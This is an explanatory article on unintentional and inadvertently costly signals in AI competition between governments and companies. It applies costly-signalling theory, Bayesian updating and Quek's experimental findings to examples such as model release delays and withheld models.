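# Inadvertent signals and misperception in AI competition between states and companies

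## Signals, costs and what an observer can infer

Inadvertent signalling between rivals takes two forms. An unintentional signal is an act that an observer reads as a message, though the sender did not mean it as one for that observer. An inadvertently costly signal is an intended message that carries a cost the sender did not foresee. Both occur in competition over artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies know little of one another's plans and look for evidence in what their rivals build, restrict or hold back from release. An observer who draws the wrong conclusion has a misperception, a false belief about another actor's intentions or abilities.

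The theory comes from economics and the study of international relations, and most of it is decades older than today's AI systems. It starts from the fact that nobody can observe an intention. A government can ask a rival whether it would really fight over a piece of territory, or whether its AI programme is only for defence, but an irresolute rival has reason to look determined and an aggressive one has reason to look peaceful. Quek (2020) writes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff, and that wars can start because states lack a credible signal.

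### Types and cheap talk

In game theory, a sender's type is the hidden characteristic that the observer wants to know. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, defines a type as the variable that summarises a player's private information. The sender knows its own type and acts, and the observer responds after seeing only the act. Two types, such as "hostile" and "restrained", are usually enough to show the logic.

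The classic models also assume that the sender's type stays fixed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) think this assumption describes governments poorly. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once their country is much stronger. A signal that was honest when the government sent it can therefore become inaccurate later. They call this the type shift problem.

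A signal, in the strict sense, is an act or statement meant to tell an observer something about the sender's intentions or abilities. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make and later go back on at no cost. If hostile and restrained governments can both announce at no cost that they mean no harm, both will, and an observer learns nothing from the announcement. The political scientist James Fearon reached a strong form of this conclusion in a 1995 model of bargaining between states. According to *The Scope of Demands*, a book chapter on diplomacy, an adversary in that model could learn nothing from the size of a costless demand.

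The result that private diplomatic conversations convey no information depends on the model's assumptions. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* explains why a threat can be informative even if the sender spends nothing to make it. The threat may cause a breach in relations that spreads well beyond the matter in dispute. A state that cares little about the matter would rather not run that risk, so a threat is some evidence that the state does care. Arguably this still fits the theory of costly signals, with the cost coming from the other side's possible reaction rather than from what the sender spends.

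### When a cost separates the types

The standard account of how a cost can carry information is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot tell more productive workers from less productive ones before hiring them. Workers in the less productive group each produce 1 unit of value, and workers in the other produce 2. Schooling does not raise anyone's output in this example, but $y$ units of it cost the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive workers $y/2$. The employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ units of schooling is in the more productive group, pays such people 2, and pays everyone else 1.

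A less productive worker ends up with $2 - y^*$ with the schooling and 1 without it, so they skip it whenever $y^* > 1$. A productive worker ends up with $2 - y^*/2$ with the schooling and 1 without it, so they get it whenever $y^* < 2$. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief proves correct.

The same condition can be written for any act. Let $c$ be the cost of the act, and let $g$ be what a sender gains if the observer believes it. The "high" type is the one that every sender would like the observer to see, and the "low" type is the bluffer. The act separates them when

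$$g_{\text{low}} < c < g_{\text{high}}.$$

The act is then worthwhile for the honest sender but not for the bluffer. Spence's example reverses this setup, since everyone gains the same amount (a raise of 1) but the costs differ. Measured in units of schooling, however, the raise is worth 1 unit to the less productive worker and 2 to the more productive one, so the general condition again becomes $1 < y^* < 2$.

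The condition can hold even when the cost is small. If $c$ is below both gains, everybody sends the signal, and if it is above both, nobody does, so in either case the observer learns nothing about type. Spence describes an equilibrium in which every applicant acquires the schooling because employers expect it, so the schooling distinguishes no one. He also points out that signals may not be available in useful amounts. If schooling came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not set the productive workers apart and three would cost them too much.

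A costly signal can also fail because a dishonest sender gains more from being believed than an honest one does. Patell and Guest find this problem when they ask how the United States could prove that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose it is on course for an AI-based advantage so large that it could get its way on everything and keep doing so. Whatever its real intentions, it wants rivals to think it restrained, since a frightened rival might attack first. An aggressive United States gains more from this belief than a restrained one, because it both avoids the war and gets to dominate, so it would accept any cost that a restrained one would. The argument holds only if the advantage is that extreme. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, and they allow that a rival with ordinary uncertainty might need much less convincing.

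In Spence's model, every threshold between 1 and 2 sorts equally well, so what counts as convincing is partly a matter of convention. The employer can hold a sensible convention because he hires repeatedly, sees what people produce, and corrects himself. But if nobody ever behaves in a certain way, he never sees evidence against his beliefs about that behaviour. Governments are often in this position, because serious crises are rare and, when one side gives way, neither side finds out for certain whether the other's threat was real.

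### Signals and indices

Spence notes that a student in his model "need not think of himself as signaling". The student may enrol simply because the wages look good, and the employer will still learn something from the diploma. A definition of signaling that covers only deliberate messages excludes this case.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had introduced a wider set of terms in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's profile of him, explains that signals are statements of intention that an actor can easily issue, while indices are evidence about its likely behaviour that is too difficult to fake or too much a part of the actor to be faked. A company's statement that safety comes first is a signal, while the share of its computing power that it gives to safety research would be closer to an index if outsiders could learn the figure.

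Snyder adds that scholars now commonly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. The translation is serviceable but loses something. A costly signal is still a message, which the observer trusts because the sender pays a price that a bluffer would avoid. An index need not be a message at all. It is behaviour that an observer trusts as evidence because it seems hard to fake, whether or not anyone meant to communicate by it. (Spence borrowed Jervis's terms and narrowed them: for him an index is a trait that a person cannot alter, such as age. In politics Jervis's own sense is the more useful.)

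Under that definition, whether something is an index depends on how hard it seems to fake, and the observer can be wrong about that. Once a government learns which of its habits a rival's analysts trust, it has a reason to stage them. Jervis wrote a good deal about how indices can be manipulated.

### Sinking costs, tying hands and two further costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a message costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. The usual example of tying hands is a public threat. A leader who makes one and then backs down incurs what Fearon calls audience costs, imposed by a domestic public that dislikes the retreat.

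A sunk cost does not change the state's later decision, because the money is gone whether the state fights or yields. The observer learns only from the state's willingness to spend it. Tying hands does affect the decision, because it makes backing down worse. An honest sender expects to keep its word and so expects no penalty. The penalty deters a bluffer only if it is bigger than what the bluffer gains by going back on its word.

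Few signals only sink costs or only tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation does both, because a state must pay for it whatever happens and it raises the state's chance of winning if war comes. Bluffing is possible in equilibrium in his model, which combines the two mechanisms, but not in the models with only one. Observers should therefore be wary of treating an expensive military move as proof of resolve.

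Quek noticed that Fearon's mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Each property has two possible values, so there are four combinations, and the literature had named only two of them.

Installment costs are incurred in the future, whatever the sender does later. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. He estimates upkeep at about $260 million a year for one NATO base with 20 warheads, compared with a total of $384 million for building the special infrastructure at existing airbases. In this scheme, announcing the base incurs no sunk cost. It commits the sender to future payments, and the observer has to guess whether they will continue. If the sender could easily stop paying, it may also need to tie its hands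 before observers take the installments seriously.

Reducible costs are those that a sender incurs now and can offset later by doing what it said it would do. A state that threatens war and builds bomb shelters spends the money whether or not it fights, but the shelters save lives if war comes, so carrying out the threat would do the state less harm. A state that buys weapons early has prepaid part of the expense of fighting. The offset can also be political, as when a government is blamed at first for raising taxes for defence but looks far-sighted if war comes.

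Quek applies this idea to a puzzle that Jervis raised. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. These moves cost little and did little for the American military position, so a sceptical observer should have discounted them, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have taken notice. His reaction is easier to understand if the shelters also made war less damaging to the United States. This interpretation was made after the fact, and Khrushchev may have been reacting to other things Kennedy did at the time, such as asking Congress for larger forces. Quek also ran experiments on the four kinds of cost and found that observers did not respond to all of them in the same way.

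### The scheme applied to AI

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote for officials who want to show or assess intentions, and took their cases from military AI, US government messages about AI and democratic values, and companies that release large language models. The table gives one of their examples for each of the four costs.

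| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | When it sends the signal | No | Large investments in facilities for testing and evaluating AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Installment | Later, at once or in a stream | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
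| Reducible | When it sends the signal | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by its later actions | Investments in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can follow |

The brief defines a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This general definition is a little narrower than the brief's own list. It fits tied hands well, but a sender pays sunk and installment costs whether it backs down or not.

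These examples are all costly, but they may not pass Spence's test, which requires that a bluffer would find the signal too costly to send. A government that plans to use AI aggressively also needs its systems to work, so it might build the same testing facility. The facility may therefore be good evidence of whether a developer cares about reliability, but poor evidence of whether it is peaceful.

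### How the observer updates

Bayes' rule describes how a consistent observer should revise a belief in the light of an act. Write $T$ for the possibility that the rival is of a certain type, say hostile, and $A$ for the act. Then

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}.$$

The observer starts with the prior, $P(T)$, which is how probable they thought it was that the rival was hostile before seeing the act. They multiply this by the probability that a hostile rival would act this way, then divide by the overall probability of seeing the act from a rival of either type. The result is the posterior, the probability of hostility they should assign after seeing the act.

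The observer's inference depends on how $P(A \mid T)$ compares with $P(A \mid \text{not } T)$. If both types are equally likely to perform the act, the observer's belief does not change, as with schooling that every applicant acquires. If only one type would perform it, the observer becomes certain, which is the case Spence's inequality describes. Most acts of governments and companies fall between these two cases.

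All the quantities on the right-hand side are the observer's estimates. They depend on its beliefs about the rival's costs and gains, which may be badly out of date, and on a prior that another observer may not share. Two ministries can therefore watch the same act and reach different conclusions without either making a logical error. The rule also has no term for whether the sender meant to communicate, so the observer can apply it to any act if it has a view about who would be likely to do it.

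In their CSET brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner observe that signals can be inadvertently costly. Their example is the American campaign for "democratic AI", meaning AI whose design and use respect human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The campaign is a deliberate message about values, but it also risks a breach with partners who do not share those values and exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy. They also note that not all signals are intentional, and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other industries and countries. A company might postpone a new model because its data centre is behind schedule. A foreign ministry that knows nothing about the data centre can still consider what kind of rival would postpone a model, and revise its opinion of the company accordingly.

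## How an act becomes a costly signal by accident

The foreign ministry in that example draws its conclusion from a delay that nobody arranged for it to see. The table classifies such cases by whether the sender meant the act as a message to that particular observer and whether the sender foresaw what the act would cost, with an example of each combination. The two foreign ministries in the table are imaginary.

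| | The sender foresaw the cost | The sender did not foresee the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The sender meant the act as a message to this observer | Ordinary costly signal: a government mobilises troops to show a rival that it will fight | Inadvertently costly signal: the United States campaigns for "democratic AI" and risks alienating partners who do not share its values |
| The sender did not mean the act as a message to this observer | Unintentional signal at a known price: Anthropic keeps a powerful model from the public for security reasons, and a foreign ministry treats this as evidence about American strategy | Unintentional signal at an unexpected price: a late data centre holds up a company's new model, and a foreign ministry takes the delay for restraint |

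The Anthropic case shows why classifying a signal requires naming the observer. On 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It had concluded that the model was too good at cyberattacks for a broad release, and it gave access to selected technology companies so that defenders could prepare first. Anthropic was clearly sending those companies a message, and it may have had governments in mind too. But an analyst in Beijing who treats the decision as evidence of American strategy is probably reading a message meant for other people. The cost of holding the model back was predictable, whoever the intended audience was. Dean W. Ball, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, explains that AI companies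 earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

The United States meant its campaign for democratic AI as a message. The CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner identifies two costs of the campaign, a breach with partners and a charge of hypocrisy. The breach could come as soon as the campaign starts, if a partner government that monitors its citizens closely takes offence, and later American conduct may not repair it. The charge of hypocrisy works more like tied hands, because critics need some American failing to point to. A rival who watched Washington lose a partner over privacy standards might conclude that it cared enough about privacy to give up the partner, when nobody in Washington had made that choice.

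The example may not belong in that cell, because a competent diplomat could have predicted that some partners would dislike the campaign. If an embassy foresaw their reaction and the White House ignored its warning, it is hard to say whether "the United States" foresaw the reaction.

### By-products, second audiences, accidents and omissions

Governments and companies often act for domestic or commercial reasons, and a rival abroad may see what they did but not why. The Japan Times (2023), in a column on the CSET brief, gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians as a precaution when tensions rise. The other side might see this as a step toward war, since a government planning to attack would also want to move its people to safety. A legislature that subsidises chip factories to create jobs also adds to the country's capacity to build military AI.

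Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, finds the same problem among companies that want to look responsible. These companies cannot choose which of their visible actions outsiders will treat as evidence about their ethics. For example, a company may publish its AI principles, and people may pay more attention to what it left out.

A message can also reach an audience the sender was not addressing. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. In the 1956 edition of *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman calls the usual protection against this "audience segregation", which means that people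 keep those who see them in one role from seeing them in another. He quotes an American guide to manners from 1839, according to which a guest who hears his host greet twenty other people just as warmly will realise that the courtesy was worth nothing, and will resent it. A government that reassures a rival in public has the same difficulty with its allies, who hear the reassurance too.

Unintended listeners can also make an intended message riskier to send. In many species, males must call to attract a mate, and *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* points out that the calls may attract predators too.

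Accidents differ because the sender did not choose the act. Goffman argues that audiences are used to treating small cues as signs of something important, so they also find meaning in accidents such as a stumble or a slip of the tongue. Such an event may unsettle them even when they know it means nothing. Suppose a software fault sends an autonomous drone over a border. The other side has to attribute the act, which means judging who performed it and whether it was deliberate. It might blame the wrong country, or identify the right one but wrongly conclude that the country ordered the crossing.

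Omissions can mislead as well. The Japan Times column describes a government that does not deploy mobile weapons in a crisis because it wants to show restraint, which can look like abandonment. An observer learns from an omission only if it expected some type of sender to act, so the essayist Henderson goes too far in claiming that choosing not to signal is itself a signal. For example, observers conclude nothing when a company does not release a model that nobody thought it had.

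### Expressions given off, and cues

In the introduction to the 1959 edition of *Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, Goffman separates the expressions that a person "gives" from those that he "gives off". A person gives expressions through words, or substitutes for words, that he openly uses to convey information. He gives off expressions through other behaviour that people treat as a sign of what he is like, assuming he had some other reason for it. In Goffman's example, a crofter's wife in Shetland listened politely to a guest's praise of the food and checked it against how fast he lifted his fork, which he was less likely to control. Observers use Jervis's indices in much the same way in international politics.

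Biologists make a similar distinction between signals and cues. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, use "cue" for a trait that did not evolve to convey information, though other animals may learn something from it. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* quotes a definition of a signal as something that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. The last condition rules out a shove, which also makes another animal move.

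The two schemes classify faked spontaneity differently. For Goffman, a feigned slip is still an expression given off, because the observer assumes the person had some other reason for the act. The biological definition depends on why the trait exists, so a slip performed for its effect is a signal, however natural it looks. An unintentional signal in politics corresponds to the biologists' cue. But the observer, like Goffman's audience, usually knows only that the act looks unplanned.

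### What happens when the observer neglects a motive

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile. The rival then takes a costly step, such as posting soldiers around its largest AI data centre. The government thinks that a hostile rival would do this with probability 0.8 and a restrained one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the rival is hostile should rise to

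$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose that thieves have been stealing chips from data centres in the rival country. A restrained government would have a good domestic reason to post soldiers, so the second probability should be 0.7 rather than 0.2. The result is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.73} \approx 33\%.$$

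The soldiers now provide almost no evidence. An observer who arrives at 63% saw the act and applied the rule correctly, and its only mistake was to overlook a motive for the act.

The second calculation slightly understates the probability that the rival is hostile, because a hostile government would also want to stop thieves. If the thefts alone would lead either type to post soldiers with probability 0.625, the restrained type's total probability of posting them rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the hostile type's from 0.8 to 0.925. The observer should then believe the rival is hostile with probability 36%, still far below 63%.

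The observer can avoid most of the error without knowing about the thefts. If it thinks there is an even chance that a domestic motive of this kind exists, the probability for a restrained rival becomes 0.45 and the answer is 43%. But the observer needs some idea of which domestic motives are likely, and officials may not have one. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn in the CSET brief that officials may misinterpret signals when they lack the context to assess capabilities across different areas of technology.

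An observer that neglects the motive is too alarmed when the rival posts soldiers, and also too reassured when it doesn't. If the rival posts none, an observer using the original figures lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile to about 10%, while one that knows about the thefts lowers it only to 22%.

The error also grows with repetition. After three such steps, an observer who treats each as separate evidence and uses the original figures will be 96% sure that the rival is hostile. With the corrected figure of 0.7, the observer would be 39% sure, and even that is too high if one wave of thefts explains all three steps.

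### Are unintended acts better evidence?

An unintended act can seem like better evidence than a message because nobody staged it. This argument has three premises: the sender did not mean the observer to read anything into the act; the sender therefore did not shape it to mislead the observer; and an act that nobody shaped to mislead is better evidence of the sender's type than one that somebody might have.

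The observer can rarely know that the first premise is true, because a good performance would also look unplanned. The second premise holds more often, though an act that was not staged for a foreign ministry may still have been staged for someone else. A minister who promises to "win the AI race" to please voters may mislead Beijing without meaning to.

The third premise is false as it stands. When a storm shuts down a data centre, nobody has staged the event, but an observer learns nothing from it about anyone's intentions. In the soldiers example, the rival was not pretending, yet the act was nearly worthless as evidence because both types would have done much the same. An unintended act is informative only if the types would behave differently when they are not thinking about the observer.

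If restrained and hostile governments behave differently when they think nobody is watching, staging makes that difference smaller. Suppose restrained governments perform a reassuring act with probability 0.8 and hostile ones with probability 0.2, and an observer starts out 70% sure that its rival is restrained. Seeing the act raises its confidence to 90%. If half of the hostile governments that would not otherwise have performed the act now do so for show, the hostile probability rises to 0.6, and seeing the act raises the observer's confidence only to 76%.

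The argument is most persuasive for acts that people try to hide. One reader of Henderson's essay objected to his very broad definition of signalling, pointing out that someone who makes an expensive anonymous donation is not signalling. The reader is right under the definition used here, but anyone who discovers the donation learns more about the donor's generosity than they would from a named gift.

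Even good evidence of this kind may not apply for long. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which the United States' current behavior may be weak evidence of how it would behave if powerful AI freed it from the constraints that other countries place on it. A rival that secretly observed American officials showing restraint could correctly conclude that the restraint was genuine and still not know what they would do with far more power.

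### Does an unforeseen cost reveal anything?

The opposite argument is that an unforeseen cost reveals nothing about the sender's type. A cost is evidence of type only because the sender chose to accept it, and a sender cannot choose to accept a cost it did not foresee.

In the mechanism that Spence and Quek describe, a cost can deter a bluffer only if the bluffer expects it. Inadvertently costly signals are dangerous because the observer sees the actual cost and assumes that the sender accepted it knowingly. Suppose a weakly committed government would gain 3 from being believed and a strongly committed one would gain 8. Both expect a campaign to cost 1, so both launch it, but the actual cost turns out to be 5. An observer who assumes that the sender foresaw this will conclude that the sender is strongly committed, since a weakly committed government would not accept a cost of 5 for a gain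 of 3. But both types launched the campaign, so the launch does not distinguish them.

*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) draws a related distinction in biology. It describes Amotz Zahavi's 1975 proposal that elaborate male ornaments harm survival because the harm itself demonstrates the male's quality, and not merely because signalling involves inadvertent trade-offs. Penn and Számadó reject his principle that signals are honest because they are costly to produce. A mating call that attracts predators endangers the caller, but that danger alone does not make the call honest.

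Even an unforeseen cost can reveal something, because governments often foresee costs in part. A government that saw a 10% chance of a cost of 5 accepted an expected cost of 0.5, and an observer can learn a little about its resolve from that. The surprise may also reveal something other than resolve. If Washington failed to see that its campaign would offend a partner, the partner has learned how much attention it gets from Washington. The campaign itself may still be evidence about American values, even if its unexpected cost is not.

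The best reply is that a sender who continues after the cost becomes visible has chosen to bear it. If the two governments whose campaign turned out to cost 5 discover this before incurring the cost, and can stop without penalty, the weakly committed one will stop and the strongly committed one will continue. Observers can then tell the two apart, which they could not do when the campaign began.

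The observer has to check how much of the cost the sender could still avoid. If the government had already incurred 3 of the 5 before it noticed the problem, only 2 remains, and even a weakly committed government would accept that for a gain of 3. Even if the full 5 is still avoidable, stopping may bring its own penalty. Suppose that abandoning the campaign would bring a domestic penalty of 4. The weakly committed government then loses 2 by continuing (a gain of 3 minus a cost of 5) and 4 by stopping, so it continues, and persistence no longer distinguishes it from a more committed government. Bureaucratic inertia can have the same effect if nobody in the government reconsiders the policy.

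In a democracy, the people who discover a signal's cost may also not be the people who sent it. Within hours of returning to office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required developers of the most advanced AI to share safety test results with the government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The decision is evidence about Trump, who objected to the requirement itself, and doesn't show that the Biden administration was bluffing. It illustrates Patell and Guest's warning that a sender's type can change.

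### When senders stage accidents

Senders can fake unplanned behaviour, just as they can fake Jervis's indices. Goffman calls this "calculated unintentionality". He reports that Shetland islanders enjoyed watching through the window as a visitor put on a sociable face just before reaching the door. Some visitors realised this and put on the face while still far from the house, so the islanders could no longer learn much from it. Goffman still thought that observers usually keep the advantage in such contests, because people are better at seeing through a performance than at controlling their own behaviour.

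He was writing about people face to face, and governments watching each other from a distance may not have the same advantage. They see less, and the sender can choose what to show them. But a government or company that wants to stage a malfunction needs help from engineers and officials, any of whom might talk.

Biernaskie and colleagues model what happens to a cue after senders start to exploit it. Their example is a bird whose tail has a best length for flying, which is greater for high-quality males. Females begin to prefer long tails, and the males then benefit from growing them longer than flight requires. With the model's scaling constants set to 1, the logarithm of a male's fitness is

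$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a - n(q))^2,$$

where $p$ is the quality that females infer, $a$ is the length of his tail, and $n(q)$ is the best length for flight for a male of quality $q$. That best length increases by $\beta$ for each extra unit of quality. A male who wants to pass for one unit better than he is must therefore grow a tail $\beta$ further from the length that suits him.

In equilibrium, tail length remains a reliable guide to quality, even though every male above the minimum quality exaggerates. The exaggeration approaches $1/\beta$ as quality rises. If $\beta$ is 2, it levels off at half a unit. If $\beta$ is 0.5, imitation is easy, and the better males grow tails up to 2 units longer than they need to stand out.

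Suppose outsiders begin to treat the amount of safety testing an AI company does as a cue to how careful it is. If careful companies would do far more testing than careless ones anyway, catching up will be expensive for the careless ones, and the cue will remain useful after everyone knows about it. If the natural difference is small, careful companies will have to do a lot of extra testing to distinguish themselves. The analogy is limited because females in the model infer quality correctly and natural selection has had time to bring both sides into equilibrium, whereas foreign ministries get few chances to check their inferences about AI companies.

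If the model is right, an observer should apply Spence's test, whether a bluffer would find the act too costly, even to behaviour that looks spontaneous. A "leaked" memo about a company's concern for safety is weak evidence by this test, because any company could arrange one. A malfunction that destroys a company's only advanced data centre is unlikely to be staged, but an observer can learn hardly anything from it about the company's intentions, as opposed to its competence.

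Suspicion can itself produce misreadings. Rosenstock warns against equating a signal's meaning with the sender's intent, because people then treat every misleading signal as a hostile act and can't question its meaning without accusing the sender of bad faith. The sender may have intended nothing by it. An observer who has learned that rivals stage accidents will also discount real ones, and a government whose drone really did malfunction can offer little beyond the explanation it would also have given if it had staged the incident.

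## When sender and receiver count the cost differently

Under Spence's test, an act is a credible signal if a bluffer would find it too costly. The observer has to estimate that cost, usually from a distance and often in units the sender does not use. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and from companies abroad. If they do, a company can take a step that would be too costly for any bluffer and still fail to persuade a ministry that does not recognise the cost.

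### What companies and governments count

Suppose an American AI company finishes a model but delays its release by two months for extra safety testing. It loses sales in the period after release when, as Ball points out, AI companies earn their margins. Some of its customers switch permanently to a competitor. A defence ministry abroad might instead consider what the delay cost the United States, which is almost nothing if those customers went to another American company.

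Both figures can be correct. The ministry makes a mistake only if it uses the country's loss to judge whether the company is sincere, because the company based its decision on its own loss. The table lists some likely differences of this kind.

| Unit | What a company counts | How a government might price the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales it gives up, which may decide whether it can afford its next model | A small sum beside a defence budget |
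| Market share | Customers who leave and may not return | Nothing, if another domestic company wins them |
| Lead time | Weeks or months before competitors catch up | Years of military or industrial advantage |
| Legal exposure | Lawsuits and fines that a public promise may invite | Very little, if its own courts rarely punish companies |
| Domestic standing | The trust of employees, customers and investors | Votes, or support within a ruling party |
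| National security | Mainly the part that reaches it as regulation or lost contracts | Often the largest cost of all |

The last row matters most for competition between states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends shaping market incentives so that companies "internalize" the costs and benefits of AI safety and security. The recommendation makes sense only if some of those costs now fall on other people. A company might therefore release a powerful model for anyone to download and treat it as a marketing expense. A foreign ministry that counts the lost military advantage could see the release as a much larger sacrifice and wonder what the United States wanted in return.

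Companies can also misjudge how much a foreign company risks or gives up when it acts. A company with a patient state lender may be barely affected by a fall in sales that would ruin a start-up living on investors' money. A public promise is riskier for a company whose shareholders can sue it than for one whose shareholders can't. An executive who judges a foreign company's pause by what it would have cost their own company may overestimate or underestimate the sacrifice.

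### Errors that cross the threshold

If being believed is worth 5 to a bluffer and 12 to a sincere sender, any signal that costs between 5 and 12 separates them.

A sincere company takes a step that costs it 10, expecting a net gain of 2 once a foreign ministry believes it. But the ministry estimates that the step cost only 3. A bluffer would accept a cost of 3 to gain 5, so the ministry concludes that the step proves nothing and keeps its old opinion. The company is left 10 worse off. If it learns from this, it will not try again, and the ministry may take its later silence as confirmation that it was never serious.

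Suppose a company takes a routine step that costs it 1, and the ministry believes it cost 8. A bluffer would not accept a cost of 8 to gain 5, so the ministry takes the step as proof of resolve. But a bluffing company would also have taken the step at its actual cost of 1, and this company was not trying to persuade anyone.

The ministry is wrong by 7 in both cases, but the size of the error matters less than whether it moves the estimate across the threshold of 5. A ministry that estimates a cost of 10 as 6 still reaches the right conclusion, while one that estimates a cost of 6 as 4 reaches the wrong one, although it is off by only 2. Estimates above 12 cause a different problem. If the ministry thinks the step cost 15, it will reason that nobody would accept that cost just to be believed, and may start looking for a hidden motive.

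The ministry also has to estimate what a bluffer would gain from being believed. Suppose it correctly puts the cost of the sincere company's step at 10 but thinks a bluffer would gain 11. It will dismiss the signal, just as it did when it put the cost at 3. A ministry could easily make this mistake if it assumes the company is acting for its government, because it will then add the government's gain to the company's.

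In practice a ministry will rarely settle on one price. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to the step having cost between 5 and 12, and suppose it thinks that the step was otherwise cheap enough for both types to take. If it began with an even chance that the company was sincere, its belief after seeing the step should be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2-q}.$$

With $q = 0.2$ this is 56%, and with $q = 0.8$ it is 83%. The formula does not include what the company actually paid, so paying more helps only if it changes what the ministry thinks the company paid.

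Two sides can agree on every payment and still disagree about the total cost if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose a company commits to paying 2 a year for five years, starting next year. A government that discounts at 5% a year values these payments at about 8.7 today. A company that badly needs cash and discounts at 30% values them at about 4.9. The company would therefore make the commitment as a bluff if it stood to gain 5 today, but the government would think that no bluffer would accept such a large cost for that gain.

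A rationalist might expect errors like these to be corrected over time, which is plausible where the same parties meet repeatedly and learn how things turned out. A sincere sender has a strong incentive to find out which costs the receiver notices. A bluffer who discovers that the receiver takes an act costing 1 to cost 8 can use it to be believed and come out 4 ahead, but once bluffers do this often enough, the receiver should stop being impressed. Such correction is less likely in AI, where the cost of a delay or a training run can change a great deal between one occasion and the next.

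### When receivers know the price

Experiments suggest that sender and receiver can weigh a signal's cost differently even when both know exactly what it is. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. They included games with real incentives, played online by workers from Amazon's small-task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and in a laboratory at MIT. A sender could attach a cost of 2, on a scale from 0 to 10, to a threat. Quek set the payoffs so that in equilibrium this cost would separate resolved senders from the rest.

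Senders to whom Quek had randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for the signal, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

Quek's later experiments on the four kinds of cost help explain this. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults on Mechanical Turk read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

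| Kind of cost | Costless (0) | Low (2) | High (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost did not make a threat more credible than a costless one. A high cost raised the credibility rating by 0.85 for sunk costs (p < 0.001) and 0.46 for tied hands (p = 0.035). Quek concludes that all four kinds of cost can improve credibility when they are high, but the evidence for installment costs is thin. Threats with a high installment cost were rated only 0.35 above costless threats, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), though they were rated higher than threats with a low installment cost (p = 0.040). Quek suggests that people discount costs that a sender has not yet incurred.

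Reducible costs, by contrast, brought a clear improvement at both levels. Quek conjectures that people find a threat believable when carrying it out would let the sender recover its money. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 offers a possible parallel. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw this report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals is cheap, but it makes a war less costly to fight. He also learned at about the same time that American forces had gone on high alert and that an invasion might be close, so it is unclear how much the hospital report influenced him.

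The three low-cost averages that fell below the costless ones may support Fearon's conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal might reveal that the sender lacks the resolve for a larger one, though each difference could be due to chance. Quek's respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that X had passed up costlier signals. A company that announces a modest safety budget beside an enormous budget for computing power may likewise suggest that it lacks the resolve to do more on safety.

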